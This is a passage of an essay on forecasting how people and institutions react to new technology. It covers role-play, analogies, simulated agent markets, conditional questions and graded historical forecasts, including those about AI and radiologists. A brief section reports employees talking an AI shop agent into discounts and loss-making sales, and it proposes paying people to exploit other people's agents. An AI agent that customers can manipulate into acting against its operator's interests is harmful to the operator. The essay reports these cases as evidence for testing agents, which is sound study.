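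Imagining the other side's point of view hardly helps. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked students and naval postgraduates to predict the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see them. The students were right 33% of the time and the postgraduates 31%, while groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. A likely reason is that each side's decision depends on offers and refusals that nobody thinks of until the negotiation starts.

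Most people would have wrongly chosen game theorists over role-play. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts estimated how accurate each method would be, and their median estimates were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that when experts relied on their own judgement, their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%.

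Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight of Green's conflicts, but its accuracy ranged from 29% to 90%, and eight is a small sample. Green also supplied the list of possible decisions, whereas someone forecasting a new reaction has to write that list and may leave out what actually happens. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) argues that role-play can reveal unlikely but important events that other methods miss. It also cites evidence that players interpret their briefing in favour of their own role, and recommends larger and more varied groups.

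### Scoring analogies

People often predict reactions by comparing a new situation with an old one, but they may choose a comparison because it supports what they already think. Structured analogies make this harder. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, describe the procedure:

1. Each expert lists past situations that resemble the new one.
2. The expert notes the similarities and differences, then rates how similar each situation is overall.
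3. The expert records which outcome each past situation implies for the new one.
4. The outcome implied by the expert's highest-rated analogy becomes that expert's forecast.

A planning lawyer might rate federal courts 7 out of 10 as an analogy for councils, because neither can refuse cases. The lawyer might give 5 to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which charges bulk users, and 2 to *Clarkesworld*, the magazine that stopped accepting stories. Only the highest-rated analogy counts, so the forecast would be that councils accept every objection and take longer to make decisions. This rule wastes some information, but it stops the lawyer from changing the forecast after seeing what the ratings imply.

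In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. They may also have been better forecasters in other ways. Few people have direct experience of cheap machine work changing an institution, so a forecaster should probably expect accuracy closer to the study's overall 46%.

The procedure doesn't prevent a biased search for analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied it to warnings about global warming, which they called an "alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, 2013). Forecasters can guard against this bias by asking people who disagree to suggest analogies, and by fixing the criteria before anyone looks up the outcomes.

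### From conflicts to prices

Green's results on conflicts don't carry over directly to forecasting how people will react when a price falls. A conflict usually involves a few parties who negotiate and then make one decision. When a price falls, thousands of people who never meet decide separately, and the forecaster needs to know how many will respond and how quickly.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* suggests that researchers could forecast the effect of a price increase by asking people to play corporate buyers and describe how they would react. But these players would not negotiate with anyone, so the exercise would be closer to imagining another person's view, which barely beat chance in Green and Armstrong's tests.

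A European government's subsidies provide a closer test. One scheme offered students up to €400 towards a laptop. Another offered parents free internet safety training, with a certificate and two months of broadband. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the response. Some used their own judgement, and some used a simplified form of structured analogies. Others used the Delphi method, in which experts make anonymous forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. A fourth group discussed analogies over dinner until they agreed.

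| Outcome | Actual result | Error, own judgement | Error, analogies | Error, Delphi | Error, group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 10 points | 12 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Time until half had joined | 3.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Parents trained | 52% | 25 points | 21 points | 14 points | 3 points |
| Parents certified | 31% | 18 points | 14 points | 11 points | 11 points |
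| Parents who took the broadband offer | 15% | 22 points | 29 points | 25 points | 15 points |

Analogies reduced the average percentage error by only 8.4%, compared with 27% for Delphi and 54.4% for group discussion. The discussion figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from one group of five highly experienced people and compares the group's single forecast with the average error of individuals. Averaging several people's guesses without discussion would also have cancelled some of their mistakes.

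Every method did badly on the timing of the laptop scheme and on broadband. Only 15% of parents took the broadband offer, so no forecast could have been more than 15 points too low. The average errors of 22 to 29 points must have come mainly from experts who expected too many parents to accept. They did so even though broadband was familiar and the subsidy was simple.

Forecasters can still use Green's results if they separate two kinds of reaction. The first is how many more residents will object when drafting is free. This is a question about demand, and a trial in a few towns would give the best evidence. The second is whether a council, a developers' association and a residents' group would then agree on new rules. This is much more like a conflict, so role-play suits it, as long as somebody has first estimated how many objections there will be.

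### Markets in miniature

Researchers can also build a small version of the future setting and watch what happens. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) created a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so mistakes harm nobody. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, questions the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

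The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. More surprisingly, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. If the first offer is ten times as likely to win as an equally good later one, the faster of two businesses gets 91% of the sales.

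A forecaster could infer that businesses in such a market would spend money on faster replies before spending it on better food. Computer-parts sellers on Pricewatch similarly adapted to a list that ranked them by price. But the builders of customers' agents could respond by making the agents wait for several offers. The experiment therefore suggests how businesses might react at first, but not how the market would eventually settle. The bias may also disappear in newer models, so a forecaster would do well to repeat the experiment with each generation before relying on the result.

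Anthropic has run trials with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions for each person's agent, according to NDTV's *Anthropic ran strange AI marketplace with agents buying and selling*. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then exchanged the goods.

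That market used Anthropic's most advanced model, and the company ran three more markets to test variations, according to *Anthropic's AI Agents Close 186 Real Deals for $4K+*. Agents using the stronger Opus model got about $4 more per item than those using the smaller Haiku, according to AI Insight Log's *Anthropic's AI‑Powered Marketplace*. This is nearly a fifth of the average deal, yet participants often didn't notice the difference.

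People can't react to a loss they don't notice, so those with weak agents may not complain or buy better ones. A forecaster who expects an arms race between agents therefore has to ask how people would find out that theirs was losing. For example, a company selling a better agent might publish a comparison.

In an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers who would never haggle with an ordinary shop may do so when software sets the prices, and testing the agent without customers would not have shown this.

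People would probably try harder to exploit the agents outside these trials. The employees were trading with colleagues for small sums, and nobody's income depended on finding a weakness. A tougher experiment would pay some participants to get as much as they could from everyone else's agents.

### Simulated respondents

Language models can also answer surveys in place of people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. The model matched about 69% of people's answers to a long social survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were at reproducing their answers.

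Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The model ranked the effects well, but a high correlation doesn't show that it got their sizes right. If it had predicted twice the true effect every time, the correlation would still have been perfect.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used a model to simulate whether customers would buy a product at various prices, and got implausible demand curves. Changing the price in the question also changed the model's assumptions about other things. A shopper who sees a high price may likewise assume that competing products are expensive, but a forecaster wants to know the effect of changing only the price.

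Newer models may be more accurate than those tested. But all three studies compared models with people in familiar situations, and survey answers have no consequences for the people giving them. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how people would react to a practice nobody has yet encountered, or to one another's reactions. Simulated respondents are most useful for trying out questions cheaply before putting them to real people.

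### Questions with a condition

These methods improve a forecast only if somebody later checks the result. "Cheap drafting will overwhelm the courts" is too vague to check. In a conditional question, the forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is if something else happens first, such as a tenfold fall in price. The question needs a measurable condition, a measurable outcome and a date for scoring. The table gives two examples.

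| Part | Lawsuits without lawyers | Objections to new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | On 31 December 2027, drafting a fixed set of 100 legal complaints as well as the best public model did a year earlier costs a tenth as much or less | In 2028, the share of planning applications with more than ten objections is at least double its 2025 level across 20 English councils chosen at random now |
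| Question | Will more than 22% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, have a self-represented party in the year to September 2028? | Will at least five of those councils require proof of identity from objectors on 31 December 2029? |
| Early indicators | Monthly filings by people without lawyers; new court rules on AI drafts | Quarterly counts of objections; council contracts for software that groups letters |
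| Scoring date | 31 March 2029 | 31 January 2030 |

The lawsuit question uses a tenfold price fall within a year as its condition because prices for a given capability have recently fallen by very roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, so the condition may or may not be met. With a deadline five years away, the condition would almost certainly be met and would add little. The forecaster has to choose the 100 complaints and write the marking rules now, to avoid adjusting them later. The 22% in the question is well above the 16.8% recorded in 2025.

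The planning question tests one step in a causal chain, whether more objections lead to identity checks. It doesn't mention the price of drafting, so it remains useful if objections double for some other reason.

It helps to answer each question twice, once assuming the condition is met and once assuming it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives the lawsuit outcome a 45% chance if the price falls tenfold and 40% if it doesn't. The small gap suggests that the forecaster doesn't think the price of drafting is the main bottleneck. But the gap isn't a clean estimate of the price's effect, because many more people may also start using AI in a year when prices fall tenfold. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give the tool to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

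Early indicators are useful only if the forecaster decides beforehand how to respond to them. For example, the rule might be that if objections have risen by less than 20% by the end of 2027, the forecaster halves the estimated chance that they will double. Without such a rule, the forecaster can easily treat any increase as support for the original forecast.

If the condition isn't met, nobody can score the answer that assumed it. Twenty questions whose conditions each have a 30% chance of being met would produce about six such answers that can be scored. The conditions should also differ, or they may all go unmet together. A forecaster who believes in a four-step chain of events can write a question for each step, with the previous step as its condition, and then tell from the scores which step failed if the chain breaks.

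## How accurate have forecasts of technology's effects been?

Few forecasters have said when their predictions should be checked, so most of the evidence on long-range forecasts comes from researchers who graded old predictions. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so.

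Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. People who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change.

The historian Jill Lepore noticed the same gap in a set of forecasts from 1968, according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018). Inventors had since built most of the expected machines, but the consequences were "wildly different" from those the forecasters had in mind. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

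Supporters and opponents of railways both expected trains to replace horses, but the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. Cheap rail transport led people to send more goods, which horses had to haul to the station. A forecaster who compared only the speed and price of trains and horses would have wrongly predicted a decline, because horses were a complement to railways.

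### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. It included a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that came true
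2. Okay: a good prediction that came true
3. Not Yet: it might still happen
4. Oops: wrong
5. What?: hard to believe anyone predicted it

Albright averaged the eight experts' grades and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. A forecast could therefore fail even though most of the experts thought it had come true. For example, five grades of "Okay" and three of "Not Yet" average about 2.4. A forecast with four grades of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" would pass, because its average would be 2.

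About 45% of the forecasts were judged accurate. The best included cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Forecasts about computing and communications were about 80% accurate, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to computers and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the improvement going. This is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing the scores, and it rests on one successful field out of nine. Fye (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from the data.

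Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks it is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", were too vague to grade reliably. There is also no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. Kahn and Wiener did very well if those experts would have given the average item a 20% chance, but badly if they would have said 70%.

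Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is easier to show. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. They described a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list were supposed to be likelier than these, so each should have had a chance above 83%. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of a general-knowledge answer are typically right 70% to 80% of the time.

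### Trends against expert opinion

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a larger study, compared forecasting methods. Mullins collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports, including Kahn and Wiener's book, and was able to check 435 of them. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead.

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within a margin on either side of the predicted date equal to 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while a 30-year forecast had a margin of nine years each way. The wider margin may partly explain why Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate than shorter ones.

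Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. The results may overstate forecasters' accuracy, since there were more than 300 forecasts that Mullins could not check, and vague or obscure ones were probably harder to check.

Fye's results suggest that experts are still useful for some questions. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen.

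### Who foresaw the telephone?

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool compared predictions of the telephone's social effects with its actual effects, and examined the methods that successful forecasters had used. He concluded that the best forecasts came from people who combined technical knowledge with market analysis. Forecasters can use technical knowledge to work out which services are possible and what they might cost, but they need market analysis to judge which ones people will pay for.

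Early telephones usually linked two fixed places, such as a factory and its owner's house. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a system in which wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. The economics favoured this system, because linking 100 customers directly to one another would take 4,950 wires, whereas linking each to a central office takes 100. Each new customer also gives the existing ones somebody else to call.

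William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, understood the equipment, but in 1879 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. His comparison covered only the messages people already sent. It left out messages that were not worth sending a boy to deliver, which would not have appeared in any existing budget.

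Bell's analysis was good, but his company could also build the system he described. Mack points out in *Is specific technological progress predictable?* that a forecast can fulfil itself by persuading people to act on it. Bell's success is therefore evidence of influence as well as foresight, like that of the genome institute that funded research towards its own $1,000 target. An outsider using the same method would probably do less well.

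### Do futurists deserve trust?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to grade people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A research group called Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses.

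| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy, all predictions | Accuracy, technology alone | Accuracy, effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

Karnofsky considers this record respectable for writers who put little effort into forecasting. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. Heinlein did much worse, getting only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

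The last column of the table, calculated by subtracting the predictions about technology alone from the total, shows the same gap that Wise found. Together, the three writers were right about technology 51% of the time and about its effects 35% of the time.

The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. An article had credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing the same list of predictions that Luu graded at 7%.

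Grading rules matter a great deal. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were "at least partly" right, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports a figure of about 20% from a book on failed technological forecasts. Luu objects that Karnofsky left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. If they all counted as wrong, the scores would fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. These are still several times higher than the scores of Luu's futurists, so this rule explains only a small part of the difference.

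Luu also objects that Arb counted as correct some statements that were hardly predictions, such as a remark that something "may well" happen. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each of these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Kurzweil usually named a year, which made it easier to show that he was wrong.

Even careful graders can disagree about what a prediction means. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The first person went into space 12 years later, but Arb graded the prediction as wrong because Heinlein was writing about ordinary people retiring to the Moon. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Its grades matched Arb's for seven of the ten predictions that both found. Arb's original project took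 about eight person-weeks, so grading old forecasts may itself become worthwhile as machine labour gets cheaper.

Karnofsky's way of choosing people is less vulnerable to hindsight than Luu's way of choosing successful forecasters. Everyone on Wikipedia's list did badly, so Luu added some people remembered for being right, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people with extreme views. Betting this way takes good judgement, but a forecaster can't use it to identify a big change until the change is already likely.

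Luu also praises Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives for 1990s memos that foresaw the importance of the internet. Yet according to *Taking apart the roads ahead*, Gates had to rewrite *The Road Ahead*, his book about the future, a year after publishing it because interest in the internet had grown so suddenly.

Karnofsky and Luu partly answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions decades ahead with a reasonable chance of being right, and the record suggests they can, at least about technology. Luu asks whether a confident futurist's predictions are reliable enough to act on, and they usually aren't. Forecasts of how a technology will change behaviour deserve more caution still, since even Clarke, the best of the three writers at predicting effects, was wrong more often than right.

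### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Strauss's defenders say he meant fusion power, which is not yet sold commercially. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence of this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from fission reactors, he repeated the prediction.

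William Laurence, a science reporter for the *New York Times*, expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete. But the president of an electricity company in Cleveland called Strauss's idea "a myth" because fuel was a small part of a customer's bill.

Suppose, for illustration, that a household pays $100 for electricity, of which $20 is for fuel, $40 for the power station and $40 for wires, staff and everything else. Free fuel would cut the bill to $80, but if a nuclear power station costs 50% more than an ordinary one, the bill goes back up to $100. Real evidence was already available in 1954, when hydroelectric power had no fuel cost and companies still metered it.

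The episode is weak evidence about expert judgement in general, because the commission's own analysts and the industry were more cautious. Strauss told the audience that he was speaking for himself.

Dixon later made a similar mistake about telephones, predicting that calls would become too cheap to be worth tracking. As Luu points out, a record of who called whom takes very little storage, and storage was getting cheaper too. Dixon accounted for the falling price of calls but assumed that keeping records would stay expensive.

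### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications business often said that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* links the 100-day version to the internet company UUNet and its owner, WorldCom. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, tested the claim against the available measurements. He found that traffic on the main American networks doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, grew roughly 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, and went back to doubling about once a year from 1997.

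The claim had therefore been true only briefly, but people repeated it for years, even though simple arithmetic would have shown the problem. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or about 17 million-fold in six years. The main American networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had grown at that rate until the end of 2000, it would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

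Odlyzko estimated that the networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000. That is roughly 1,200 to 2,100 times the level six years earlier, so the popular claim implied about 10,000 times too much traffic. The estimate is rough because most companies kept their figures private. But people sometimes exaggerated even when figures were public. In March 2000 the chairman of London's internet exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, while the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

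Businesses based plans on the claim. James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, cited it to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not keep up with demand. Odlyzko thought the claim had helped inflate telecommunications share prices.

Records from the Swiss academic network show that traffic grew only slightly faster, and only for a short time, after the network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States at the end of 1998. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic from the United States rose 88% a year and capacity rose 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell to about a fifth of its starting level.

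Odlyzko's explanation is that people wanted quick responses, and a link responds faster when it is mostly empty. People similarly bought fast computers and left them idle more than 99% of the time. Once equipment is cheap enough, leaving it mostly idle can be worthwhile if it saves waiting. A forecaster who assumed that users would fill all the capacity they could afford would have predicted far too much traffic.

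### What the better forecasts had in common

Many of the successful forecasts extended a trend in cost or performance that had been measured for years. But many bad forecasts also relied on trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth was steady or slowing, not accelerating.

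A correct forecast of costs isn't enough to predict what people will do. Dixon was roughly right about how far the cost of a telephone line would fall, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of lines by 2005. Almost no one has a use for a tenth line, even a free one, though a second helps a family that often needs to make two calls at once. Mobile phones and broadband then removed much of the need for the second line. Dixon had expected digital technology and mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, but did not work out how this would affect ordinary lines.

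Forecasters can predict an effect correctly but be wrong about the technology that produces it. Pew Research Center describes a 1982 report that predicted electronic information services would be fairly common in homes by 1998. Many people at the time expected such services to reach televisions or special terminals through telephone lines or cable. The internet replaced them, but people used it for what the report had listed, including messages, shopping and looking things up. People had already been doing these things by slower means, so the forecasters did not have to imagine a new need.

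The evidence conflicts on whether expertise improves forecasts. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters succeeded because they understood their subjects deeply, whereas Wise found that experts did hardly better than anyone else. Wise's evidence is stronger, because Luu chose the successful forecasters knowing that they had been right. Pool's work suggests one way to reconcile the two. Technical experts may know how a telephone works but not who will pay for one, and they need to know both to predict its effects. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what is technically possible, but poor at judging which inventions would make commercial sense.

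None of this gives a reliable way to pick out good forecasts in advance. Mullins tried to use features such as a forecast's method, subject and time span to predict whether it would be accurate, but could not build a model that worked.

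## How accurate have forecasts about AI's effects been?

Researchers can test what an AI model can do, but its effect on workers also depends on what employers choose to buy and how much of the work customers want. People often overlook this and read a forecast of AI's capabilities as a forecast of what will happen to workers. Several famous forecasts about AI went wrong because they left out employers' choices and customers' demand.

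### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* counted more than 4,300 academic citations. Frey and Osborne reached the figure in four steps:

1. Machine-learning researchers read descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computers could do the whole of each job.
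2. Frey and Osborne took nine ratings of every occupation from a US government database. The ratings covered things computers found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 judgements, then estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations.
4. Frey and Osborne added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 70%.

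An occupation at 71% therefore counted in full, and one at 69% did not count at all. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, described the total as a share of jobs "at risk of automation". They had said in 2013 that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, and gave the timescale only as perhaps a decade or two. Many newspapers still reported the total as a forecast of job losses.

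The method also treats all jobs within an occupation as alike. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used workers' own reports of their tasks, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of the day on work that computers could not do.

In *Behind the Headline Number*, Borland (2019) compared the 2013 probabilities with changes in US employment up to 2018 and found them no more useful for predicting which occupations would grow or shrink than an older method that rates how routine each job is. IndustryWeek extended the comparison to the end of 2021. By then, employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, one of the occupations rated most at risk, and fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the occupation rated least at risk. Across all occupations, those with higher risk scores tended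 to have lower job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores explained about 7% of the variation.

The two decades from 2013 end in 2033, and AI is much more capable now than it was in 2021, so the scores could still look better. But the forecast has also been partly wrong about what AI can do. The model treated originality as protection against automation, yet writing and illustration were among the first things generative AI did well.

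### What happened to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten, according to Inside Story.

The ten years have now passed. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

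Hospitals had plenty of software to choose from. The United States had 25 approved AI products for radiology in 2016, and regulators approved another 253 in one recent year, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

One explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halves that time, a radiologist saves 18% of the working day and can handle about 22% more patients, so a hospital whose caseload grows by 30% would still have to hire.

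Caseloads have been growing. Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 93 million CT scans in 2023, roughly 30% more than in 2007. The population is ageing, and doctors order more scans when scans are quick and easy to get. Some software adds to the work. Prashant Warier, who runs a company that sells AI for medical imaging, told Issue Number One that its value was "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload". Finding more disease early means more follow-up scans to read.

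Liability also keeps people in the job. A radiologist normally signs each report and can be sued for missing a tumour. A hospital that let software report on scans without a radiologist would have to find an insurer willing to cover the software's mistakes, even if it made fewer than a person. Liability and partial automation can explain why hospitals kept their radiologists, but explaining why they hired more requires rising demand.

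Gans, an economist who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about software from his advice about training. The advice also assumed that hospitals would quickly replace people and that demand would not grow much. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but a medical student who followed the advice would have given up a very well-paid career in a field that is short of staff.

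### Copies made for a single job

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. He called such a copy an em, short for emulation, and used ordinary economics to work out what people would do if copying one cost almost nothing.

One result was a practice that would be absurd with human workers. An em with a job to do would make a temporary copy, which Hanson called a spur. The spur would work for a few hours, report back, and then end or retire. An em engineer could plan a large system and split into many spurs, each building one part.

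Coding agents now do something similar. An agent with a large task starts several sub-agents, gives each a piece and collects their reports, and the sub-agents then stop. Hanson had already identified the economic reason, which is that it makes sense to start a worker for a job that lasts minutes when starting one costs almost nothing.

The main practical difference between Hanson's spurs and sub-agents is what they know when they start. A spur would remember everything its original knew, so it would need no briefing, whereas a sub-agent usually starts with only written instructions. Suppose an agent has read 100,000 tokens about a project and wants ten sub-agents. Giving each one everything it has read means processing a million tokens, while ten briefings of 2,000 tokens come to only 20,000. The briefings take one-fiftieth as much processing, but the agent has to prepare them, and a sub-agent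 may make a mistake because of something its briefing left out.

Much of the book follows from ems being human. They would have friends, ambitions and views about whether a spur should agree to end, and competition between them would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware. Language models are not copies of particular people, and companies start and stop them without negotiating. Hanson also expected ems to arrive before other software could match people at most jobs, which now looks very unlikely. The sub-agent is a striking match, but people noticed it only afterwards, and nobody can check many of the book's other predictions because ems don't exist.

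### Five predictions for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. To write this story about the next five years of AI, he imagined 2022 in detail, assumed it had happened, then imagined 2023, and so on.

The table grades five of the essay's predictions about how people would be using AI by 2026.

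| Prediction | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for practical help | Right | More than a billion people use AI |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | Right | Agents write software and do other office work |
| People ask chatbots about their feelings, and competition leads companies to let chatbots claim to have them | Partly right | People do ask, but companies have chosen different answers |
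| People play video games with an AI companion that is also a friend | Wrong | AI companies have not made this a major product |
| Most people keep to one of a few separate internets, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda | Wrong | People with opposing politics still share the largest sites |

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who agreed that the predictions about games and separate internets had failed. Having a model play a video game is expensive because it must process a constant stream of images, and a company would earn little from it. Kokotajlo said the prediction had needed "more napkin math about the business side", meaning that he had foreseen that AI could play games but had not compared the cost with the benefit.

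Kokotajlo's propaganda prediction relied on a trend in 2021, when technology companies were moderating political speech more and more. He expected them to use AI for it and their opponents to build rival services. Several companies then moderated less, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also counts the predicted rise in propaganda as a miss. Kokotajlo is less sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

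*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's essay and judged 19 of them completely correct. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society, the same gap that Wise found in forecasts from before 1940. These grades are rough, since one person assigned them in about an hour. Kokotajlo wrote the essay as one plausible story without giving probabilities, so nobody can tell from its mistakes whether he was overconfident.

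### Developers who thought they were faster

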